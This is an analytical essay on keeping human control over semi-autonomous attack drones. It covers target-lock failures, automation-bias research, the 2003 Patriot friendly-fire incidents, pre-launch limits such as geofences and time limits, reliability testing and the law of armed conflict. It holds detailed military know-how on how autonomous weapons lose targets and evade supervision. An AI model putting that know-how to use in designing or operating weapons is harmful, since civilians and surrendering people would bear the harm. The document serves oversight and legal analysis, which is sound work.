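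A strict threshold for identifying the target could help with some failures that nobody can correct by radio. If the man being followed disappears behind a wall for ten seconds and could be any of seven people when he comes out, the software would break off instead of picking one. The threshold would also waste drones on targets that were only briefly hidden. The document gives no test results showing how often the software breaks off when it should.

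Tracking confidence is also a poor guide to whether an attack should continue. A tracker that has switched to a bystander by mistake may follow him with high confidence. If the intended target raises his hands, a good tracker keeps following him, and its high confidence then counts in favour of continuing the attack. The drone would need software that recognizes surrender and treats it as a reason to stop. Teledyne FLIR mentions "operational constraints" but doesn't list surrender, wounds or the arrival of civilians among them. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack in some of these situations, and checking image quality doesn't meet that requirement.

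An abort may be temporary. Teledyne FLIR states that after breaking off, its drone can reposition, hold, or meet up with a reconnaissance drone before attacking again. In comparing the drone with older systems, the company lists re-attacking among the things it does autonomously. AeroVironment advertises something similar for the Switchblade 600, but there the operator orders both the abort and any new attack, whether on the same target or a different one. Teledyne FLIR says that customers can move from human approval to fully autonomous operation by changing the software configuration, so two drones that look identical may differ in whether a human approves the next attack.

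A second pass can improve control if the drone regains its link to the operator between passes. The operator then gets a fresh picture of the man and can decide again, this time perhaps with more than a few seconds. If the drone instead circles inside the jammed area and attacks when its tracking improves, the man gains only the time it takes to circle, and the operator may not know that the first attack was broken off.

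## Whether the operator can judge well enough to intervene

Even if the link holds until impact and an abort command arrives without delay, the operator still has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what it means, and overrule a drone that seems to be following its target correctly. Much of the research on how well people do this comes from aviation and air defence, so it applies to drone operators only by analogy.

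### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) points out that people sometimes favour a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it, and that knowledgeable users can make obvious errors this way. A drone operator with this bias might approve a box labelled "infantry" without noticing that the man inside it is carrying a spade rather than a weapon.

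People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. For example, an operator might order a second attack after the drone's software has rightly broken off the first. *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) discusses both too much trust and too little as ways military AI could cause trouble between states. Telling operators to be more sceptical would reduce excessive trust but encourage algorithm aversion.

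Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which some or all of the aircraft's features were hidden. In most rounds, the participant then received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could switch answers. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was right, and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

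Participants switched their answer in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. That figure seems to include rounds in which the suggestion agreed with their first answer, so they must have switched more often when it disagreed. The table shows how the estimated chance of switching after AI advice varied with participants' prior knowledge of AI.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak, in between | Highest level |
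|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overestimate their understanding, and people who know more recognize its limits. The differences are modest, however, and very few participants scored near the top of the knowledge scale, with only 25 answering both knowledge questions fully correctly.

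Switching is also not always a mistake, because it includes moving from a wrong answer to a right one. In the practice rounds, with clear pictures and no time limit, participants got an average of 2.65 answers out of five right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is almost guessing has good reason to take advice, but an experienced operator watching clear video has much less. Participants who did better in practice switched a little less. Harder pictures and less time raised switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, a small effect but relevant to operators who have a few seconds and a blurred image.

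The participants were ordinary members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can fairly represent military operators, since fairly junior personnel do this kind of identification in the armed forces. But their experiment can't show what those personnel do after months of working with the same machine. The best-documented case of such long-term use comes from the invasion of Iraq.

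### The Patriots in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and shoots them down with missiles. On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The computer had mistaken it for a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the Iraq war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two killed friendly airmen.

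The British inquiry blamed the loss of the Tornado partly on the failure of its identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the Patriot's software also used criteria that were too wide for identifying anti-radiation missiles, and that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* adds firing doctrine, crew training and "autonomous" operation of the battery. FlightGlobal (2004) connects the autonomous operation with the battery's communications equipment, so "autonomous" probably means that the crew was working independently of its headquarters, not that software fired by itself.

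American investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and rules (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The crew had about 60 seconds to decide (*Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed*, The Times, 2004), which is 1.5 times as long as the whole attack in the invented case.

A Patriot operator who stopped to think might have doubted the computer. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times for its article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British". But the control station displayed the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review, and an icon for a missile looks the same whether or not the computer is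 right. A drone operator with live video is better able to catch a mistake, as long as the picture is clear enough to show that the computer's label is wrong.

Hawley, of the US Army Research Laboratory, studied why the Patriot crews trusted the system so much. The general who requested the study had complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley traced that trust to decisions others had made years earlier. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers never fully fixed the problem and trainers did not teach crews about it. The Patriot community's culture encouraged crews to react quickly and to trust the system "without question". Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. As the system took over more of the work, operators gradually became supervisors, but their training still consisted largely of drills. The Army's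 board of inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

These findings are strong evidence that automation bias contributed, but they can't show how much. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined the incidents separately and warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. It also criticized the identification transponders and the poor exchange of information between air-defence systems. Even a crew with perfect judgement would have had little information to judge by if neither its own equipment nor other units' had identified an approaching aircraft as friendly.

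### Why a good machine can still be wrong often

The Defense Science Board's figures help explain how a system can earn an operator's trust and still be dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, so the two mistaken Patriot attacks amount to only one for every 20,500 sorties. But real targets were rare: the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, so two of the 11 American engagements were mistakes.

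The same thing can happen with drone software that picks out people as possible targets. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, ten of whom are enemy soldiers. If the software flags 90% of the soldiers and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians, it will flag nine soldiers and about 20 civilians, so more than two-thirds of the people it flags will be civilians. An operator who has heard that the software is "98% accurate" with civilians could easily assume that anyone it flags is almost certainly a soldier.

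Along a line of trenches where 990 of the 1,000 people are soldiers, the same software would rarely flag a civilian. An operator who learned to trust it there and then moved to the town would trust it too much. These figures are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

### Approving an attack and failing to veto one

Hawley considers supervision effective only if soldiers make the final decision to fire, without "uncritical acquiescence" to the machine's recommendations. Someone who approves every recommendation is formally in the loop but adds very little. Bode and Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control*, using the Patriot as a case, that human control can become nominal.

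Designers can still influence what happens when an operator's attention lapses. If the drone needs the operator's approval to attack, it won't attack during a lapse, but if the operator can only veto an attack, it will go ahead.

For example, suppose software proposes 100 attacks, ten of them wrong. The operator properly examines 70, including seven of the wrong ones, and the other 30 go ahead while she is busy with something else. She recognizes 80% of the wrong attacks she examines and never rejects a right one.

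| | Attack needs approval | Attack proceeds unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks carried out | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Right attacks carried out | 63 | 90 |

The veto system completes 27 more of the attacks that the army wants, so a commander might prefer it, but it also triples the number of wrong attacks. If the operator approves the 30 unexamined attacks out of habit, the approval system produces the same results as the veto system, although the army can say that a person approved every attack.

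Operators may also find it harder to veto a machine's decision than to make the decision themselves. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people who move from making decisions to monitoring a machine become less aware of the situation and find it harder to intervene. The paper's own study is a survey of public opinion, so it adds no new evidence on this point. But the idea is plausible for drones, since an operator who starts watching only when the software raises an alert has missed whatever happened before.

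With last-mile guidance, the pilot moves from deciding to monitoring as soon as the drone locks onto the target. A pilot who has just committed to an attack may be slow to accept evidence that it was a mistake.

### Supervising several weapons at once

An operator who arrives late lacks what is usually called situational awareness, which means perceiving one's surroundings, understanding them, and anticipating what will happen next. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, notes that people can lose it when they have too much to do, or when they have too little and become bored or complacent.

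Cummings built a simulation of the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that its controllers can redirect in flight, and tested it on 42 US Navy personnel. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map. A second helped the operator choose new targets and had a chat box where superiors sent questions. The operators' main job was to redirect missiles when the situation changed, and Cummings told them repeatedly that the chat was their lowest priority.

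Many of the participants answered the chat first anyway. Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after an alert to redirect a missile, and those people scored worse overall. The correlation was −0.29, so chattiness accounted for less than 10% of the variation in scores. She had not planned this analysis and calls it exploratory. It is still a useful warning for designers of drone operators' screens, because a ten-second delay would take up a quarter of the attack in the invented case.

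Operators in the simulation supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and their performance fell significantly on three measures when they had 16. The evidence on situational awareness is less consistent. Cummings tested it by sending operators questions through the chat box and found no significant difference between workload levels, though she suspected that the questions were not sensitive enough or that the chat was distracting people. A separate analysis of the simulation found that awareness fell with 16 missiles.

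The task is realistic for cruise missiles. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* describes a 2015 test in which a real Tomahawk took a photograph, accepted a new target in flight and then circled to await instructions. But the limit of somewhere between 12 and 16 does not carry over to attack drones, because the Navy operators were matching missiles to targets on a map and did not have to judge from video whether a man was surrendering.

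A simple calculation suggests that the limit for that kind of judgement is much lower. If ten Warmates, WB Group's claimed maximum for one operator, all attacked at once and the operator looked at each picture for four seconds in turn, a full round would take 40 seconds. That is the whole time from marking to impact in the invented case, so each target would get one look. If a man raised his hands just after the operator had moved on, nobody would see it. With four drones, the operator would return to each picture every 16 seconds, and with one, the operator could watch continuously. Attacks might be staggered in practice, and the company doesn't claim that anyone can supervise ten dives at once.

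*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem will grow as each soldier becomes responsible for more robots, while under stresses that civilian research seldom includes, such as injury, sensory impairment or the death of a team leader. The argument is based on an imagined scenario and earlier literature, so the paper does not measure these pressures.

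### What a day of training can teach

The automatic functions also let more people fly attack drones. Manual FPV flying requires constant control of pitch, roll, yaw and throttle, and takes many hours to learn. CSIS reports that the automatic functions take between 30 minutes and a day to learn, based partly on a Ukrainian instructor's account. The makers of ZIR say operators can learn the basics of their targeting system in one day.

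These figures describe how long it takes to learn a tool. Recognizing a surrender, a wounded man or a medic is a different skill, and so is knowing that the drone's lock on a target tends to fail when people cross paths. CSIS doesn't say how long soldiers spend learning these skills. Some of them may have had years of military service before their day with the software, so a short course is not evidence that they judge badly.

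Still, soldiers who spend weeks learning to steer a drone by hand also spend that time looking at people and vehicles through its camera, which may teach them more than flying. A soldier who learns to flip a switch in half an hour misses that practice unless somebody provides it another way. If the pattern that Horowitz and Kahn found applies here, a short course could even produce the kind of user who relies on AI most, someone familiar with it but unaware of its limits. That is only a guess, since they measured general background in AI, not training on a weapon.

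The Patriot crews had far more than a day's training, but it didn't prepare them for the machine's errors. Hawley observes that crews who are good at routines come to believe they are ready for combat. The Defense Science Board recommended training crews on confusing situations that include surprises. For a drone crew, that could mean simulated attacks in which the lock jumps to a bystander or the target drops his rifle halfway through.

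### Tired and frightened pilots

FPV pilots work close enough to the front to be targets themselves, so comparing automation with a calm, attentive person, as critics sometimes do, can be misleading. CSIS lists fatigue, psychological stress and the danger of counterattack among the reasons Ukrainian forces want more automation. A pilot under these pressures can misidentify someone even without automation, and can continue after a mistake out of fear or anger.

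Steering by hand also takes attention. In the last seconds of a manual attack, the pilot has to correct for wind and the target's movements while watching video that may be delayed, and can easily miss a child at the edge of the image. With a target lock, the pilot could stop steering and watch the scene. CSIS argues similarly that automatic target recognition lets operators concentrate on higher-level decisions, and claims that the software can detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye.

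Automation can also perform better with human guidance than alone. In a simulated mission where a network of unmanned vehicles searched for, tracked and neutralized targets, human guidance improved performance by up to 50%, but it did not significantly help with tasks that needed fast and precise calculation.

The argument about attention is convincing for one pilot with one drone. It is weaker if the army uses the time saved to give that pilot three more drones, and the sailors Cummings studied show that people don't always give their spare attention to the most important task. CSIS provides no data on how often tired pilots attack the wrong person, or on whether pilots notice more once the software is steering. The success rates it reports count hits, so rightly aborting an attack doesn't raise them.

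### How to find out

A fair test would compare similar crews with and without a target lock. Researchers could show them simulated attacks, including some that should be stopped because the target surrenders, a civilian arrives or the lock slips. They would need to record both how many wrong attacks each crew stopped and how many right ones it abandoned, since counting only the first would give a perfect score to a crew that aborted everything. Some sessions should follow a night without sleep.

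The test would need about 435 wrong attacks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference by the usual statistical standard, if crews steering by hand let 10% of those attacks go ahead and crews with a lock let through 5%. That is affordable in a simulator. Repeating the test with one, four and ten drones per person would show how quickly the benefit of automatic steering disappears as the number of drones rises. Half the crews could approve each attack before it happens, and half could only veto attacks. Varying the length of training would show whether a day is enough.

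A simulator can't reproduce the fear of being killed, so armies would also have to study real attacks. They could do much of this using video recorded by the drones. Reviewers who don't know whether target lock was on could judge whether each attack should have continued. They would need to review every attack, including misses and aborted attacks.

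## Limits set before launch

Once the radio link is down, the only controls left are those set before take-off. A crew can confine the attack to an area, end it after a set time, restrict what the drone may treat as a target, prevent it from picking a new target after losing the first, or have it make itself harmless. The current US directive on autonomous weapons requires limits on area and time. A weapon must complete its attack within a timeframe and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. Without a link it can't get that input, so it must end the attack.

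The area limit is recent. The 2012 version of the directive limited only time, notes Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted it, in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". But the current directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander who intends a six-hour search of 100 square kilometres could still comply.

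In the invented case, the drone flies its last 12 seconds without a link. Suppose the crew has set it to continue, and one of these things happens in that time:

- the man raises his hands;
- he walks into a group of other people;
- he disappears behind a wall for ten seconds, and the software picks somebody else from the seven or so people who could be him.

### A bounded area

Fortune (2015) described a geofence for civilian drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI. The system compared the drone's satellite position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot, and stopped the drone from entering them. A weapon's geofence can instead mark the only area where the weapon may strike, so the software must also locate the target. It calculates the target's position by adding the target's measured distance and direction to the drone's own position, so an error in the drone's position carries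 over to the target's.

The fence also has to leave room for the target to move. The man covers 56 m in the 40 seconds from marking to impact, so the crew might draw a circle with a 60 m radius around the place where they marked him. If the drone's estimate of its position could be off by 14.5 m, as after the five-kilometre flight described earlier, the software has to stop the drone 14.5 m short of the line to be sure of staying inside. If the man walks straight outwards, he reaches that inner limit after 32.5 seconds, and the drone breaks off 7.5 seconds before it would have hit him. A crew that wants the attack to succeed therefore has a reason to draw the fence wider. With one person per 100 square metres, widening the radius from 60 m to 75 m raises the number of people inside from about 113 to about 177.

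If satellite positioning fails together with the link, the position error may hardly grow on a short final approach. The motion-sensor error used as an example earlier adds only 0.7 m in 12 seconds. After five minutes of searching it adds 450 m, so the drone can't reliably stay inside a 60 m fence. An expert interviewed by UNN gave the example of a drone that has to fly 200 km on its own, and said an error on the way could make it a threat to civilians or friendly forces.

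In the invented case, the fence prevents none of the three harms because they all happen well inside it. The fence would help if the crew had excluded a nearby school from the flight area, provided the school was on the map.

A fence also doesn't identify the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* imagines a brigade that sends drones against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks in the area. A tank averaging 15 km/h could be 5 km away after 20 minutes, so a fence sure to contain the whole formation would cover about 79 square kilometres. Other vehicles in that area could easily match the tanks' description.

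### A time limit

A time limit is the easiest limit for a drone to follow because it needs only a clock, which keeps running when jamming or fog stops other sensors from working. Choosing the length is difficult. If the crew allows 45 seconds from marking, the drone still hits at 40 seconds in all three versions of the case. A limit short enough to help would have to run out less than 12 seconds after the link fails, which would also end every attack the operator still wanted.

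Time limits are more useful for keeping a crew's knowledge of the area from going out of date. They restrict how far away civilians can start and still arrive before the attack ends, though they don't stop anyone from entering the area. Suppose an attack is limited to 40 seconds, and the crew has checked that nobody else is within 300 m of the man the drone is following. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s would need more than three and a half minutes to reach him from outside that circle, but a car at 15 m/s would cover the 300 m in 20 seconds. To rule out cars, the crew would have to check 600 m in every direction. For a drone that searches for 30 minutes, the distance is about 2.5 km for pedestrians and 27 km for cars, and no crew can watch an area that large.

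### A restricted target profile

A crew or manufacturer can restrict the target profile to, for instance, tanks or radar transmitters. The drone then needs a sensor that can tell a tank from a tractor, even in bad light or from an unfamiliar angle. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that the software compares camera images with examples loaded beforehand and does not understand the situation as an operator does. A tank that its crew has abandoned can therefore still match the target profile.

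Even a perfect sensor only narrows the range of possible targets. *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes weapons that strike whatever matches a generalized profile, so the user does not choose or even know the specific target. Bode and Watts want such weapons used only against objects that are military by nature and kept out of populated areas. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* similarly suggests using them only where no civilians are present. Few drones could check that condition themselves, because they would have to recognize civilians, including those indoors.

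A profile restricted to military vehicles would have prevented all three harms in the invented case, but only by ruling out the attack. Such a profile would not protect someone standing next to a vehicle. In Zaporizhzhia, the software had reportedly learned to recognize propane tanks, and three people died.

A narrower profile for people, such as "person carrying a rifle", could in principle exclude someone who surrenders, because he would no longer match after dropping his rifle, as long as the software kept checking. But at 5 cm per pixel, a rifle 90 cm long appears as a line of about 18 pixels, and so does a spade, so the software could confuse the two. A wounded man lying on his rifle might also still match.

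### A ban on choosing again

The software can obey a ban on new targets only if it detects that it has lost the old one. This is simple if the man disappears behind a wall, because no box appears where the software predicts he will be. A crew could set the drone to break off after two seconds without sight of him, when probably nobody else is close enough yet to be mistaken for him. In the third version of the case, this rule ends the attack eight seconds before the man comes out, and nobody is hurt by mistake.

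The rule fails when the box slides from one person to another without a gap, as it might when the man walks into a group, because the software then has no loss to react to. It also doesn't help a man who surrenders in full view, because the drone never loses him. A stricter limit wastes more attacks. For example, a half-second rule would have ended the robot's pursuit of the small drone, described earlier, at the first long interruption, even though the software found the drone again every time.

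The 2023 text of the US directive no longer contains the 2012 version's explicit rule against attacking unselected targets after a lost link. It still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only what an operator has selected, and Scharre notes that a weapon with any autonomous mode now needs a review by senior officials. A drone may still continue towards its original target after losing the link. Earlier models of the Switchblade 600 could do this, according to Just Security.

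The 2023 definition also covers "fire and forget" weapons that find their target only after launch. Their crews must rely on tactics to maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. That might work well against a ship on an empty sea. But a camera with a 40-degree view, 300 m from the man, covers a strip about 218 m wide, which in a village could include dozens of people.

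### Self-deactivation

A drone that has broken off its attack still carries a live charge. Depending on the design, it can explode at a chosen moment, switch the charge to a safe state, or rely on a battery running down until the charge can no longer fire. Each method needs a trigger, such as a timer or the loss of the target, and a mechanism that still works after a crash. Someone who finds the drone in a field may not be able to tell by looking whether it has deactivated itself.

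Small failure rates matter when armies use many drones. In an invented example, if 3,000 out of 10,000 drones come down without exploding and 2% of those fail to deactivate, 60 live charges are left on the ground.

Disarming the charge when the link fails would protect the people around the man from the explosion, so this limit helps most if he has walked into a group. The drone would still hit him, and at 25 m/s it would strike as hard as if it had fallen 32 m, which could kill him.

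| Limit | He raises his hands | He walks into a group | The software picks somebody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m geofence | no help | no help | no help |
| 45 seconds from marking | no help | no help | no help |
| Military vehicles only | prevents the attack | prevents the attack | prevents the attack |
| Break off after two seconds out of sight | no help | helps only if the group hides him | prevents the harm |
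| Charge made safe when the link fails | impact may still kill him | prevents the explosion, not the impact | impact may still kill the wrong person |

The two limits the US directive requires therefore have no effect in any version of this case. They would matter if the drone missed the man and searched for someone else, because it would have to stay within 60 m and stop after five more seconds.

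*Operationalising human control*, published on the Australian military website Grounded Curiosity, argues that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control during use. The surrender supports that argument, because the only limits in the table that are certain to save the man are those that forbid attacks on people.

### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose an army tests how often the two-second rule fails by flying unarmed drones at volunteers. On each flight, one volunteer walks behind a screen and a different one comes out on the other side. The drones break off correctly in all 300 flights. The failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare fault may not have appeared in those flights.

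If the drone fails with probability p, the chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher failure rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique with no recorded complications is safe.

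| Clean trials | 3/n | Exact upper bound | Failures in 10,000 uses at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 2,590 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 10 |

Showing 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence takes exactly 2,995 tests without a failure, according to the documentation for `reliability`, a software package for engineers. If one of those tests fails, the results no longer show 99.9% reliability at that confidence. One failure in 300 flights raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

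Ukraine reportedly used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. At that scale, a safeguard that has passed 300 tests without a failure could still fail about 99 times if every flight depended on it.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If the army flies 60 times at each of five sites, and the software either always works at a site or always fails there, the 300 flights count as only five trials, and the bound is about 45%. Each trial must also test the limit. A flight in which the volunteer stays visible throughout provides no evidence about what the drone does when he disappears.

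Combining limits can add less protection than expected if a single fault can disable them all. For example, a geofence and a time limit that run on the same computer both fail if it freezes. If each fails in 1% of flights, the chance that both fail together can therefore be higher than the 0.01% found by multiplying the two rates.

The US directive sets no acceptable failure rate and leaves a senior official to set minimum thresholds. The 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended. The current version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The new wording is also more realistic, since no number of successful test flights can rule out a failure.

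### New software, new ground

The 300 flights tested one version of the software. If the manufacturer retrains the part that recognizes people, the new version may mistake a bush for the man, fail to detect that he has gone, and so break off less often, even if the two-second rule is unchanged. Strictly, the count of clean trials then goes back to zero. Testers may reasonably give the old flights some weight after a small change, but they can't calculate how much from the formula.

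Engineers usually repeat old tests after an update to check that what worked before still works. The US directive requires them to confirm that changes have not degraded critical safety features, using simulation where feasible. A computer can easily run thousands of old flight videos through the new software. However, each video shows only what the camera saw while the old version was steering. If the new version would have turned left instead, the video can't show what the camera would have seen after that turn.

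Armies also want to update their weapons quickly. The directive requires proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Running 3,000 test flights of ten minutes each takes 500 hours. A unit facing a new kind of jamming may not want to wait that long, and while it waits, it keeps using the old version with its known faults.

New terrain weakens the evidence in a similar way. If 290 of the 300 flights were over open fields and ten were in streets, the army has only ten trials in streets, which support only "below about 26%". Snow, smoke or a different style of uniform could matter as much. The directive requires monitoring for changes in the environment that call for more testing. An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review must pass it again if its algorithms, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those approved, though the Deputy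 Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

These rules bind only the US military, and they may soon change. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security.

### Civilian drones

The best-known geofences on civilian drones have become weaker. DJI introduced its system in 2013 as a voluntary safety feature to keep pilots from accidentally flying near places such as airports and prisons. Even in 2015, users with verified accounts could unlock some zones themselves, as Fortune reported. On 13 January 2025, DJI turned its US no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones", a year after it began making similar changes in the UK and several EU countries (DJI, 2025). The app still displays a warning but no longer stops the flight, even over airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires, according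 to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*.

DJI argues that the operator bears final responsibility and that aviation authorities now have their own maps and enforce their own rules. It tells US pilots that they must still get permission from the Federal Aviation Administration before flying in these zones. It also points to Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and position in flight so that the authorities can find out whose it is. This makes enforcement easier but does not stop a drone from entering a restricted zone.

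Both measures work best on people who want to obey the law or fear being caught. A hobbyist who gets a warning near an airport will probably land. A state can build drones with its own flight software, which has no manufacturer's map in it. An armed group may get drones from a state or assemble them from general-purpose parts. Neither has much reason to broadcast its position to an enemy. The maps would also be of little use in a war, because they mark airports and prisons, not the field the man in the invented case is walking across.

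## What the law of armed conflict requires of the attacker

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, binds a state whatever its drones' flight software does. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States is not, though it accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026 states agreed only to keep working on a possible instrument until 2028, the Turkish outlet Anews reported.

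Drone crews work under the same rules as gunners and bomber pilots. Geneva Call's guidelines, *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), take their rules from the Geneva Conventions, their protocols and Ukrainian law, including the criminal code.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Soldiers are generally lawful targets even when unarmed, although medics and chaplains are not. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

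An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Those circumstances can change during a drone's flight. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to purely civilian use before the strike. If the crew approved the strike while the bus was carrying soldiers, the drone would hit a bus that was no longer a military objective.

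Proportionality limits the harm that an attack on a lawful target may do to civilians nearby. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no ratio of civilians to soldiers. The test depends on what the attacker could expect, so a crew with good reason to think a field was empty doesn't break this rule just because a child was hiding in the grass.

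Precautions are the steps attackers must take to follow the other two rules. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must also choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit.

The word "feasible" leaves attackers some discretion. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* lists factors that affect what is feasible, including the urgency of destroying the target, the accuracy of the available weapons, the safety of the attacker's own forces and the need to save some weapons for more important targets. A crew with a fibre-optic drone ready to fly might have to use it in a village instead of a radio-controlled one that is likely to lose its link. A crew that has only radio-controlled drones can't take that precaution, but it can wait until the street is empty.

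### A classifier that is wrong half the time

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers who are in doubt about whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. When software sorts people into fighters and civilians, the crew can estimate the probability that a person flagged as a fighter is a civilian. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people in an area are fighters, and the software flags 95% of the fighters and, by mistake, 5% of the civilians. Half of the people it flags would then be civilians.

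| | People | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Civilians | 950 | 47.5 | 902.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95 | 905 |

On average, the software flags 47 or 48 people from each group, so half the flags are wrong. As in the earlier example of the town, this happens because civilians far outnumber fighters.

A drone that attacked everyone the software flagged would be attacking civilians half the time. The army couldn't defend those deaths as proportionate, because proportionality concerns incidental harm to people near a target, and these civilians would be the targets.

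For nine out of ten flags to be right, the share of civilians wrongly flagged would have to fall from 5% to about 0.56%. For 99 out of 100, it would have to fall to about 0.05%. A person who checks each flag can also help. If the rate stays at 5% and an operator catches 80% of the mistakes without ever rejecting a real fighter, they would approve about 57 people as targets, and one in six of them would be a civilian.

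The Protocol doesn't set a percentage at which doubt ends. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue against a single threshold of certainty, which they think doesn't reflect how targeting works in practice. If they are right, a crew might need to be surer about a man walking down a village street than about one firing at its own troops. But a one-in-two chance of being right hardly seems enough when the crew has time to take another look.

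### When the scene changes after approval

In the invented case, the operator marks a soldier on open ground, and the drone reaches him 40 seconds later. Suppose people are waiting at a bus stop 50 m ahead of him. Walking at 1.4 m/s, he gets there after about 36 seconds. The link fails after 28 seconds, so nobody can cancel the attack when he arrives. An attack that looked proportionate when the operator approved it may be excessive where the drone explodes. If the crew knew about the bus stop, or could feasibly have found out, it had to take the people there into account before approving the attack.

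The ICRC applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapon systems, holding that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active, including any changes they can reasonably foresee. Its analysis excludes weapons that are autonomous only in functions such as navigating or locking on to a target that a person has already defined. Article 57 still applies to those weapons because it covers all attacks.

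The crew can manage this assessment if the lock is reliable, because they have to consider only one man and the 56 m he can walk. If the lock can slip to another person, they also have to consider everyone he might pass. When a drone searches a village for half an hour, there are so many possible strikes that the crew can hardly assess them one by one. The only practical way to reduce the number is to set limits before launch.

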